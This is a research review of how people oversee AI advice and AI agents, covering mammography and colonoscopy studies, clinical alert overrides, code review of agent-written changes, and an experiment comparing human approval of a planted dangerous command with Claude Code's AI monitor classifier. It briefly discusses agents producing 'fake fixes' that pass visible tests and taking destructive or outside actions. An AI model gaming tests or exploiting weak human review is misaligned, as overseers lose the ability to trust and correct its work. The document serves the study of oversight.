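Disease is far more common in reader studies than in clinics, because the studies would otherwise need thousands of images. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) examined how this affects radiologists. Three breast radiologists reread 758 mammograms from a Swedish screening programme, first without AI and then, six weeks later, with it. Half of the mammograms came from women who developed cancer within two years. As in normal Swedish screening, two radiologists read each mammogram and discussed any that either had flagged.

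The table compares their decisions with the original ones. d' measures how well the radiologists told cancer from healthy tissue, and c measures how much evidence they needed before recalling a woman. Both are calculated here from the published rates.

| Reading | Cancers found | False alarm rate | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original screening | 61% | 2% | 2.4 | 0.9 |
| Study, without AI | 81% | 33% | 1.3 | −0.2 |
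| Study, with AI | 75% | 14% | 1.8 | 0.2 |

Nobody had told the radiologists how common cancer was in the study. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think the radiologists gradually realised how common it was and became readier to recall women, which fits the fall in c. But d' also fell, which a lower threshold does not explain. The original radiologists could see earlier mammograms and knew about symptoms and past biopsies, while those in the study had only the current images. A reader study can therefore make radiologists seem readier to object and less skilled than they are at work.

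The AI's threshold suited ordinary screening, and its advice moved the radiologists back towards that threshold. With the advice, they found 16 cancers that they had missed without it, but missed 39 that they had found without it. False alarms fell by more than half and d' rose, so the advice also helped them distinguish women with cancer from women without it. Counting only the 39 missed cancers would hide this improvement and suggest that the AI misled them.

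### From the laboratory to the clinic

The studies differ most in where the wrong advice came from and how much of it there was.

| Study | Source of the advice | Cases with wrong advice | Did the readers also work without AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | Researchers | 12 of the last 40 | No |
| Bernstein and colleagues | Researchers | 12 of 90 | Yes |
| Kim and colleagues | Commercial AI | 10 of 20 | Yes |
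| Taib and colleagues | Commercial AI | 28 of 60 | Yes |
| Schlicker and colleagues | Researchers | 20 of 40 | Half of them |

In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) notes that the error rate in Dratsch's experiment is far higher than that of systems in clinical use. It is unclear which way this distorts the results, because people tend to catch a larger share of errors when errors are frequent, but may take less care in an experiment, where no patient can be harmed.

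Bernstein and colleagues tried to encourage effort by saying they would compare the radiologists' performance. They could not recreate the threat of a lawsuit, which might make radiologists more careful in general but also less willing to overrule an AI. Two of Kim's readers said they would feel compelled to follow up an aneurysm marked by the AI even if they doubted it was there.

Fake advice lets researchers choose where the errors go, but these errors may be too easy to catch. Bernstein's radiologists, working alone, found 97% of the cancers that the fake AI labelled normal, while the NHS readers found only 71% of the cancers that a real product had failed to mark. This comparison is only weak evidence because the images and readers were different, but a cancer that a good AI misses is probably hard for people to see as well.

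Progress in AI does not make the older experiments obsolete, because what they measured is how people respond to a wrong suggestion. They are no guide to how often a current system is wrong, and its overall effect depends on both. Suppose an AI raises the share of cancers that radiologists find by ten percentage points when it marks the cancer, and lowers it by 32 points when it does not, as in the NHS study. If m is the share of cancers that the AI fails to mark, radiologists find more cancers with it as long as

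10 × (1 − m) > 32 × m, which gives m < 24%

A system that overlooks 10% of cancers would then do more good than harm, even though readers using it miss many of the cancers it overlooks. The ten-point gain is hypothetical, and the calculation makes the doubtful assumption that people don't rely more on a better system.

### Remedies

Thomas Dratsch has suggested showing radiologists how confident the AI is, teaching them how it reasons and making them feel accountable for their decisions, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). Confidence scores may have helped the NHS readers dismiss false marks, but they can't help in the same way when the AI overlooks a cancer, because there is no mark to score.

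Explanations have had mixed results. In *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists’ decisions*, Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues (2023) gave 92 radiologists 15 mammograms with an AI-suggested category for each breast. Eight of the 30 suggestions were wrong. Some radiologists saw only the suggestions, while others could also open a heatmap of suspicious areas, or a heatmap and a list of features such as the shape and density of a mass. In a second experiment, some first watched a video about the strengths of medical AI, its weaknesses or both. The radiologists tended to follow the suggestions, right or wrong, whatever the explanation or video.

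Heatmaps did better in a study described in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, cutting the share of biased decisions among junior radiologists from 41.7% to 20.0%. Even with heatmaps, about one in five manipulated cases misled the radiologists overall. A heatmap probably helps when it exposes the AI's mistake, for example by highlighting an irrelevant area, and harms when it makes a wrong suggestion look well founded.

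Training may not be enough either. In a trial summarised by NEJM Clinician, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT. The researchers inserted serious errors into the answers some of them received, and these physicians reasoned significantly worse. Sánchez points out that every participant had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether the course reduced the harm.

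Some of the problem may have little to do with AI. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice impaired physicians about as much when they thought it came from a human expert as when they thought it came from an AI. People may even be more critical of a machine. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, radiologists giving a second opinion had about twice the odds of reaching the right decision after a wrong AI reading as after a wrong human one. Final accuracy was still lower when the AI read first (80.8% compared with 85.0%) because the AI raised more false alarms.

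Most of these remedies aim to help clinicians recognise a mistake, but clinicians who recognise one may still choose the wrong care. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* describes an experiment in which trainee radiologists chose a BI-RADS category and a plan for each patient. In 19.4% of the cases where they chose the correct category despite a wrong AI estimate, they still changed the plan to follow the AI.

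## Trials and records from clinics that use AI

In the reader experiments, wrong AI advice led radiologists to miss cancers they would have found alone. Yet screening programmes tend to find more cancers when they use similar tools on ordinary patients. These results are compatible because the AI is wrong about a smaller share of patients in a clinic than in most experiments, and a clinic's totals include the patients the AI helped as well as those it harmed.

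### The Swedish trial

The strongest clinical evidence comes from MASAI, a randomised trial of almost 106,000 women in Sweden's breast screening programme. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. In the other group, an AI system first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores up to 9, and two read the 7% that scored 10. Radiologists saw the score from the start but were instructed to read the images before turning on the AI's marks around suspicious areas.

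*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added results for the trial's main outcome, the number of interval cancers. These are cancers that screening did not find and doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
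| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Radiologists using AI found 29% more cancers at screening, did 44% fewer readings and recalled only seven more healthy women. Most of the additional cancers were small and invasive, which doctors want to find early.

The result for interval cancers is less clear. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) reports that AI reduced them by 12%, but the confidence interval runs from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The trial met its goal of showing that AI-supported screening was not much worse on this measure.

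The higher share of cancers found at screening should also be interpreted cautiously. The AI group had 420 cancers and the control group 355, although randomisation should have made the groups similar. Some of the difference may be chance, and some of the additional cancers would probably have been found at a later screening or never caused harm. If both groups had had 93 interval cancers, the share found at screening would still have risen to 78%. About two-thirds of the improvement therefore comes from finding additional cancers at screening, and only a third from fewer interval cancers.

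Hernström and colleagues deliberately showed radiologists the risk scores to create a "beneficial bias". They wanted radiologists to flag low-scoring mammograms, where cancer is rare, less readily and high-scoring ones more readily. In detection theory terms, the score moves the reader's criterion. This helps when the score is right, but a cancer with a low score gets only one reader, and the score gives that reader a reason to dismiss it. Some cancers do score low. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, a retrospective study, found that the AI version used in MASAI gave its top score to 87% of the cancers found at screening and 45% of interval cancers.

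### Routine screening in Germany

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on PRAIM, a study of 461,818 women at 12 German screening sites. When radiologists used AI, they found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 when they did not. They also recalled slightly fewer women (37.4 per 1,000 compared with 38.3).

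PRAIM was not randomised. The 119 radiologists chose for each mammogram whether to use the AI software, and some used it mainly for mammograms that the AI had tagged as normal. This made cancer rarer in the AI group, so the researchers adjusted for it. Before adjustment, the cancer detection rates were 6.4 per 1,000 with AI and 6.0 without, so much of the apparent benefit depends on the adjustment being right.

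The AI tagged 154,891 mammograms in the AI group as normal, and radiologists found cancer in 20 of them. Nobody knew how many other cancers the radiologists had missed in these mammograms. If they missed 20, they caught 50% of the AI's errors, and if they missed 180, they caught 10%.

The "normal" tag may have led radiologists to overlook some cancers. The AI had also analysed the control group's mammograms, although the radiologists reading them did not use its software. They found cancer on 25 of the 107,164 that it classed as normal, or 23 per 100,000, compared with 20, or 13 per 100,000, in the AI group. But the comparison is based on only 45 cancers, and the groups may differ because radiologists chose which software to use. Radiologists in the AI group also recalled a slightly larger share of the women whose mammograms the AI classed as normal than the control group did, so they were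 not simply approving everything. For most women in the AI group, only one of the two radiologists used the AI, so a colleague who never saw the tag may have found some of the 20 cancers.

Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the mammograms tagged as normal. The AI group would still have found 16.7% more cancers than the control group, compared with 17.6% in the actual study. Reading these mammograms, which made up more than half of the total, had almost no effect on the number of cancers found. That could be because the AI overlooked few cancers or because radiologists missed most of those it overlooked.

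### How joint results can hide a reviewer's misses

MASAI and PRAIM both measure how radiologists and the AI perform together. Suppose 100 women in a screening programme have cancer, and the AI marks 85 of the cancers and misses 15. The table shows invented results for radiologists working with and without the AI.

| | Cancers | Found without AI | Found with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI marks the cancer | 85 | 65 | 82 |
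| AI overlooks the cancer | 15 | 9 | 1 |
| **Total** | **100** | **74** | **83** |

The programme finds nine more cancers with AI, which benefits patients. But the radiologists now catch only one of the 15 cancers the AI misses, though they would have found nine of them without AI. A trial that reported only the totals would show a clear success, but not that the radiologists now miss cancers they would have found on their own.

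The general formula is:

share of cancers found = s × a + (1 − s) × r

Here s is the share of cancers that the AI marks, a is the share of those that radiologists recall, and r is the share of the AI's misses that radiologists catch. In the table, raising r from 7% to 60% would add eight cancers to the total. If the AI marked 95% of cancers, the same improvement would add fewer than three. The joint result therefore depends less on whether radiologists catch the AI's errors as the AI gets better.

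A reader who always agreed with a good enough AI system could even outperform one working alone, while catching none of the system's mistakes. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested Google's mammography AI on 115,973 NHS mammograms, with 39 months of follow-up. The AI alone detected 54% of the cancers, compared with 44% for the first human reader, but had a slightly higher false alarm rate (5.7% compared with 4.8%).

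To measure r, a screening programme would have to find the cancers that the AI missed, including those diagnosed later, and check how many of the women with these cancers the radiologists had recalled.

### Colonoscopy without the AI

Clinicians can catch an AI's misses only if they can still find disease without its help. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) looked for a loss of this ability at four Polish centres. In late 2021, the centres introduced an AI tool that marks polyps on the screen during a colonoscopy, and they used it on some days but not others. The researchers counted how often 19 experienced endoscopists working without AI found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

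In the three months before the centres introduced the tool, the endoscopists found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months afterwards, they found adenomas in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without AI. The drop was six percentage points, with a confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points.

The endoscopists may have become worse at searching, but the patients had also changed. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more people from their waiting lists. The total number of colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, but Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks other differences probably remained. Zhou also notes that the study has no data on how long the endoscopists spent inspecting the bowel, and busier endoscopists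 may have hurried. The drop was larger at the centres that had started with the highest rates, so part of it might be a return to normal after an unusually good period.

Even with the AI on, the endoscopists found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a smaller share than before the centres had it. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the endoscopists may have got worse and the AI made up for only part of the loss.

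A few months seems a short time for people with an average of almost 28 years' experience to lose a skill. They may instead have got used to waiting for the AI's marks and searched less actively on days without them. In a letter about the Polish study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that clinicians redirect their attention when a tool takes over part of a task. They recommend regular practice with the AI off and separate audits of performance with and without it.

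A later Norwegian trial did not find a lasting loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
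|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate after the AI was removed differed significantly from its rate before. The results for experienced endoscopists make a drop as large as the Polish one unlikely, at least for polyps of this size, but they don't rule out a smaller drop. The inexperienced endoscopists may have improved with practice during the trial, which could hide some loss. Three of them also did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

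The trial is also not an exact replication, because the Norwegian endoscopists stopped using AI altogether, while the Polish ones kept switching between working with and without it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade once endoscopists stop using AI. That would not reassure a hospital much if its staff use AI every day, because their situation is closer to the Polish one.

AI might even help people learn. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that endoscopists who had trained with AI later did better without it than conventionally trained colleagues, though the study included only six people.

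### Overridden alerts

Hospitals also record how often clinicians override automated alerts, such as prescription warnings. Some alerts come from simple rules and others from predictive models. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* cites override rates above 90% for medication alerts. Such a rate could mean that clinicians ignore the warnings or that most of the warnings are wrong.

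*Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* describes a medical centre where clinicians received an average of 48 alerts per admission, 92% of them clinically insignificant. A clinician who judged every alert perfectly would have overridden 92% of them, and a lower override rate would have meant acting on useless warnings. Some alerts are also faulty. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* lists one meant for staff admitting patients to hospital that also appeared by accident when outpatient staff opened a record.

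Clinicians' reasons for overriding alerts can be more informative than the override rate. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, clinicians overrode 59.6% of 1,243 alerts about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. In 88% of those overrides, they said they would repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient first. Many of these clinicians were postponing a decision, and the override rate doesn't show whether they later made one.

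*Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers 2,361 warnings from 2020 to 2024 about giving certain painkillers to patients whose genes make them break the drugs down slowly. Clinicians overrode 37% of the warnings, ranging from 4% in emergency care to 57% in rheumatology. In 96% of the overrides, the patient had a record of taking this type of painkiller before. The clinicians may have known the patient tolerated it, or they may have renewed a risky prescription out of habit.

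Following up patients can help show whether the AI or the radiologists were right. In MASAI, the AI flagged 655 mammograms as extra high risk, and radiologists were told to recall these women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. They did not recall 61% of them, or about 400 women. Only 82 women in the whole AI group had an interval cancer, so at least 318 of the 400 did not. By that standard, the radiologists were right at least 79% of the time when they overruled the AI's strongest warnings, although some of these women may have had a cancer that was found at the next screening.

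PRAIM's software warned radiologists when they were about to clear a mammogram that the AI found highly suspicious. They rejected 1,156 of the 2,233 warnings, or 52%, and accepting the others led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Eisemann and colleagues did not yet know how many of the rejections were mistakes and planned to follow the women for two to three years.

Following up every alert would still cover only the cases in which the AI issued one. When the AI wrongly classes a mammogram as normal, there is no alert to override, so a radiologist who agrees with it does not affect the override rate.

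## Experiments and surveys on reviewing AI-written code

A programmer who approves faulty code leaves no more trace of the mistake than a radiologist who agrees with a wrong "normal" label. But code is much easier to experiment on than patients, because researchers can plant bugs in it without endangering anyone.

In most software teams, a programmer submits a change to a shared program as a "pull request". In code review, a colleague looks at the added and deleted lines and can approve the change, comment on particular lines or ask for corrections. The change becomes part of the program when someone merges it. AI agents now submit pull requests too, so code review has become one of the main ways people check an AI system's work.

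Planted errors work well in studies of code review because it is often clear what counts as an error. If a function that should convert numbers to base 16 uses base 8, anyone can run it and confirm that it is wrong. Reviewers also attach their comments to specific lines, so researchers can tell whether a reviewer found the planted bug or complained about something else. Researchers can also use the share of planted bugs that reviewers find to estimate how many genuine bugs remain, a method called defect seeding.

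### How many planted defects reviewers find

In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) planted 48 defects in 12 short programs and had 29 developers review the programs. When developers worked without AI, the median review reported 50% of the defects in the program. Only about 14 of the 48 defects were functional bugs, which make a program do the wrong thing. The others made the code slower or harder to maintain, for example by duplicating part of it. The kind of defect had no significant effect on the odds of finding it, but 14 functional bugs are too few to rule out a large difference.

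Reviewers can easily miss security flaws if nobody tells them to look. *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021) describes an experiment on code that failed to check users' input properly, a weakness that attackers often exploit. The researchers told participants who missed the flaw that one existed and asked them to look again. According to *Software Security during Modern Code Review* (2022), developers often missed this well-known flaw at first, but many found it after the warning. Those who found it then evidently knew enough to recognise it but hadn't applied that knowledge the first time.

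A general instruction can also help. In an experiment with 150 participants, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) report in *Less is More* that asking reviewers to focus on security made them eight times as likely to detect a vulnerability. Adding a security checklist gave no significant further benefit. If "eight times" refers to probability, at most one reviewer in eight found the flaw without the instruction. If it refers to odds, the rate could have risen from, say, 30% to 77%. Either way, a detection rate measured when reviewers know to look for security flaws will probably overstate what they catch in ordinary reviews. The instruction may also raise their false alarm rate.

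In *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions*, Singh, Sovrano and colleagues (2026) asked 385 participants to review a code change that included a suggested revision, which was sometimes incorrect. Participants accepted incorrect revisions more often when the code was complex. The size of a change seems to matter too, though the evidence is less direct. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, cite large studies in which bigger changes received a smaller share of useful comments.

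The effect of reviewing speed is harder to establish. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) cites an eye-tracking study in which people who looked at faulty code for longer found more bugs. The extra time may have helped them, or they may have lingered on lines that already looked wrong. Randomly assigning reviewers different time limits would help separate these explanations.

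### Whether it matters that an AI wrote the code

Early research focused on people writing code with AI. In a 2023 experiment by Neil Perry and colleagues, 47 participants worked on security-related programming tasks, some with an AI assistant. Those with the assistant wrote less secure code but were more confident that it was secure, as Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) recount in *Plausible Is Not Enough*. AI systems write much better code now, so the experiment is a poor guide to how secure AI-written code is today, but it is still a good reason not to treat a developer's confidence as evidence that they have checked the code well.

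In *Helpful or Harmful?*, Biolo, Tezza and colleagues (2026) describe the later findings as mixed. In their pilot, eight PhD students repaired security flaws with and without a small OpenAI model. Two of the 16 repairs made without AI passed the functional tests but failed the security tests, compared with none of the 16 made with AI. The researchers expect the opposite result from their planned study of 60 developers, but the pilot is far too small to settle the question.

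Other researchers have tested whether people review code differently when they think an AI wrote it. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases* (2026), Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues had 447 Microsoft engineers review the same four pieces of code, three of which contained planted bugs. A note saying that the author had used AI had no detectable effect on the engineers' ratings of the code or the author, or on how many comments they left. Describing the author as junior lowered the ratings. Almost all of these engineers used AI to write code themselves, so people who rarely use it might react differently. Some engineers may also have overlooked the note.

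In an eye-tracking experiment by Khojah and colleagues, 32 software practitioners reviewed human-written code, parts of which were falsely labelled as written by an AI tool. Participants looked at the labelled parts for longer, by up to 60% for one complex passage, and many said they reviewed them more thoroughly. But their eyes moved across the code in jumps of about the same length with or without the label, which suggests they did not read the labelled parts more closely.

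An AI label had a clearer effect on students. *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches* (Iannone, Camporese and colleagues, 2026) analysed how 79 master's students and 14 professionals chose between two repairs for each of four security flaws. AI models had written all the repairs, but after each choice, the researchers falsely said that a human had written one of the two. Participants abandoned their choice in 17% of cases when they thought an AI had written it, and in 6% when they thought a human had. The difference came entirely from the students. Professionals switched in two of 28 cases under each label, though a sample this small could miss a moderate effect.

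Singh and colleagues also found that a human or AI label had no significant effect on whether people made the right decision. This result is the most relevant to oversight because it covers both misses and false alarms. The other three experiments measured opinions, attention and preferences. Butler and colleagues counted comments but didn't report how many identified a planted bug, and Khojah and colleagues deliberately didn't score detection. Iannone and colleagues used genuine AI-written code, but both repairs in each pair had passed the relevant tests, and the researchers didn't score either choice as wrong.

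These experiments therefore show more about how people react to an AI label than about how many of an AI agent's own bugs they catch. A direct test would give reviewers a mix of sound changes and changes containing bugs that agents had introduced themselves, then record how many bugs the reviewers caught, how many false alarms they raised and how long they took.

Reviewers' self-reports cannot replace such a test. In a survey of 239 practitioners by Rahman and colleagues, 61% said they required more evidence before approving AI-written changes than human-written ones. 44% said they would block an AI-written change if they had unresolved doubts, compared with 19% for a human-written one. These answers suggest considerable caution, but participants in the eye-tracking experiment also believed they were being more thorough.

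### AI help for the reviewer

In 2024, OpenAI published a study of CriticGPT, a model it had trained to find mistakes in ChatGPT's code. To create training examples, people inserted bugs into the code and described them. CriticGPT caught more bugs than paid human reviewers but also reported some that didn't exist. People working with it caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer imaginary ones.

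Tufano and colleagues got a less encouraging result with an ordinary version of GPT-4. The developers in their study reviewed some programs without AI, some with a review written by GPT-4, and some with a supposedly automatic review that listed every planted defect.

| | No AI review | GPT-4 review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted defects reported by the median reviewer | 50% | 50% | 100% |
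| Average number of issues reported | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Different lines that reviewers commented on | 484 | 371 | 407 |

GPT-4's reviews already contained 42% of the planted defects on average, so the developers added little to them. If they had kept those findings and caught half of the remaining defects, the same rate as when they worked alone, they would have found about 71%, assuming the defects GPT-4 missed were no harder for people to find. The gap between that estimate and the 50% they found with the AI's review still suggests that many developers stopped searching beyond its comments. Developers who started from the same AI review also tended to comment on the same places in the code, which supports this explanation.

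The extra issues in the GPT-4 condition were mostly minor, and the AI reviews neither saved time nor made developers more confident. Developers kept 89% of GPT-4's points on average. They also kept nearly all the points in the complete review, but those were all correct, so we can't tell from this condition whether they would have rejected a false one. Tufano and colleagues suggest showing the AI's review only after people have submitted their own.

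AI reviewers have improved considerably since then. Yang and colleagues tested them on 1,000 changes to open-source programs, each of which had introduced a bug that people later confirmed. In its five most important comments on each change, the best system identified 71.9% of the bugs. It caught 79.6% of those that human reviewers had found before the change was merged and 64.2% of those that people discovered only afterwards. The second figure suggests that AI can catch many bugs that people miss, but it doesn't show that AI is the better reviewer overall, because that group includes only bugs that people hadn't caught before the merge.

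Relying on an AI reviewer's comments does less harm when the AI is better. In the GPT-4 experiment, developers seem to have found only about one in seven of the defects that the AI missed. If reviewers did the same with an AI that caught 72% of defects, together they would catch about 76%. If they found half of what it missed, the total would be 86%. The extra ten points could matter a great deal if those bugs were serious. The best system's misses were also unevenly distributed. AI reviewers did worse on large, mixed changes and on bugs that required knowledge of distant parts of the program, and their scores fell sharply on one company's private code.

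Every change in this benchmark contained a known bug, so it can't provide a false alarm rate. Records from ordinary work suggest how many comments people find useless. At the company in *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024), developers closed 26.2% of an AI tool's comments without acting on them, and one complained that some of the "mistakes" it flagged weren't mistakes. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (2026) cites research in which 60–70% of AI comments remained unresolved. Neither figure is a false alarm rate, because developers may ignore a comment that is correct but trivial, or act on one that is wrong.

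A respondent at the same company worried that reviewers would assume the bot had already mentioned every problem. Participants in the GPT-4 experiment behaved in much the same way. A team could measure how common this behaviour is among its own reviewers by planting bugs that the AI reviewer is known to miss.

### Checking the code but not the commands

Reviewing an agent's code can miss harm from the actions the agent asks permission to take, such as opening a file containing passwords or contacting an outside service, because these actions may leave no sign in the finished code.

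Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers about how they review the code their agents write and approve the actions their agents take. About half said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code. Of these careful reviewers, 61% often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others. The difference could easily be due to chance, so careful code review was not a useful sign of careful approval.

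The 61% figure sounds more alarming than the answers for individual actions, where the share of all respondents who often approved without close review ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or outside tools. Some of those approvals may be reasonable, such as when the agent works in an isolated copy of the system. But developers who gave their agents more independence were no more likely to use safeguards, and they tended to approve more actions without close review.

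Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers more careful either. Among those who had heard of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers may learn of more problems because they supervise loosely, so the survey can't show that awareness makes them less careful.

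These results are all self-reported, and the researchers discarded nearly two-thirds of the submissions, many because people had answered too quickly. The survey also can't measure how many harmful actions got through. Few respondents could have counted them, because only 20% logged or audited their agents' actions.

One habit that did carry over was inspecting the changed lines of code. Developers who did this were less likely to let through four types of action, including destructive commands. But 69% of respondents agreed that line-by-line review couldn't keep up with the amount of code agents produce.

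### Why tests, merges and reversals are poor substitutes

Teams that haven't measured a detection rate may cite other figures, such as the share of changes that pass automated tests. Tests check only what their author thought to check. Biolo and colleagues run hidden tests to expose what they call "fake fixes", which are repairs that pass the visible tests but leave the security flaw in place. An agent that writes both the code and the tests can build the same misunderstanding into both.

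Reviewers may also be less careful when they know that code has passed its tests. In the experiment by Iannone and colleagues, participants knew that every repair had passed its tests. Professionals mentioned security in 27% of their explanations, compared with 49% for students. The researchers suspect that the professionals assumed the repairs were secure and judged them on other qualities, such as readability.

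A merged change is even weaker evidence, because it may never have had a human reviewer. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 changes that agents had submitted to popular open-source projects. Fewer than 13,000 had any recorded review, and in 59% of those, all the reviewers were AI agents. Some people may have read the code without leaving a comment, but the merge record doesn't show whether they did.

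Records of later bugs depend on someone finding the bug and tracing it to the right change. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that a smaller share of merged agent changes than of human ones had introduced bugs, though the difference was significant in only one of the periods it compared. It identified those changes with an algorithm, and such algorithms make mistakes. When Yang and colleagues used one to build their benchmark, they discarded 37% of its links between bugs and changes after an AI model checked them. Even a correct count wouldn't show whether merged agent changes had few bugs because the agents wrote good code or because reviewers caught the bugs.

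Counting reversals, in which a team undoes a merged change, misses bugs that nobody has noticed and bugs that the team fixed another way. Suppose an agent submits 1,000 changes, and 40 pass the tests but contain a serious bug. Reviewers stop ten of the 40, a detection rate of 25%, and merge everything else. Users notice six of the 30 remaining bugs, and the team reverses three of those changes and repairs the other three. The reversal rate is 0.3%. If the reviewers had approved all 1,000 changes without looking, and the same share of bugs had led to reversals, the rate would have been 0.4%.

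## Experiments on people supervising AI agents

Researchers can plant a known harmful action among an agent's requests to see whether the person approving them stops it. Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, published a large experiment of this kind in August 2026.

### A dangerous command among routine requests

Claude Code can ask the user to approve or reject a command before running it. In "auto mode", an AI monitor decides instead. An AI monitor is an automated system that reads an agent's activity and blocks or flags suspect actions. Anthropic's monitor is a classifier that looks for actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment.

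Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares the classifier with people. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers to do coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage, because only the text had changed.

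The testers rejected 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. With this many testers, chance could plausibly move their rejection rate by only about two percentage points either way.

Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a person approved, and that people rejected six that the classifier allowed. The rest of the table can be calculated from the totals.

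| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tester rejected** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

People caught about 15% of the dangerous commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it missed, so some commands were evidently hard for both to catch. Having a person check whatever the classifier allowed would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

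This matters for estimating the end-to-end miss rate, the share of harmful actions that no layer, automated or human, stops in time. Multiplying the two miss rates gives 9.5%, but the actual rate in this experiment was 10.4%. The difference is small because people caught so few harmful actions. It could be much larger with better reviewers if they also tended to miss what the classifier missed.

The testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in the session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. Research on rare errors would predict some decline.

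The size of the decline is less certain. Someone who approves everything without reading gets through prompts quickly, so the testers who reached their fiftieth prompt may have been careless from the start. Anthropic doesn't report how the vendor chose which prompt to replace. The overall rate is much closer to 17% than to 5%, so the late figure probably comes from a minority of the testers. Giving everyone the same number of prompts and randomizing the position of the dangerous one would isolate the effect of repetition.

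### How far the 13.6% applies

Anthropic gives no matching false alarm rate for the testers or the classifier, so nobody can calculate d' or c from these results. Suppose the testers rejected 3% of harmless commands, about the share of all prompts that Claude Code users reject in practice. Their d' would be about 0.8, which means they could tell dangerous commands from harmless ones to some extent but were reluctant to object. If they rejected 13.6% of harmless commands, the same share as for dangerous ones, their d' would be zero. The classifier's 89% is just as hard to interpret.

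Testers may have been more careful than they would be at work because they knew they were being evaluated, or less careful because they had no code or customers of their own to protect. A tester might also have noticed the dangerous command and approved it because nothing in the disposable environment was worth saving. The experiment counts that as a miss, though the same person might have rejected the command at work.

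Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the average can't show how much people differed. Everyone may have had about a one-in-seven chance of noticing, or one tester in seven may have read every command while the others read none. Clearer prompts might help in the first case, while choosing different reviewers might help more in the second. Showing each person several dangerous commands would distinguish these possibilities, although a tester who caught one would be more alert for the next.

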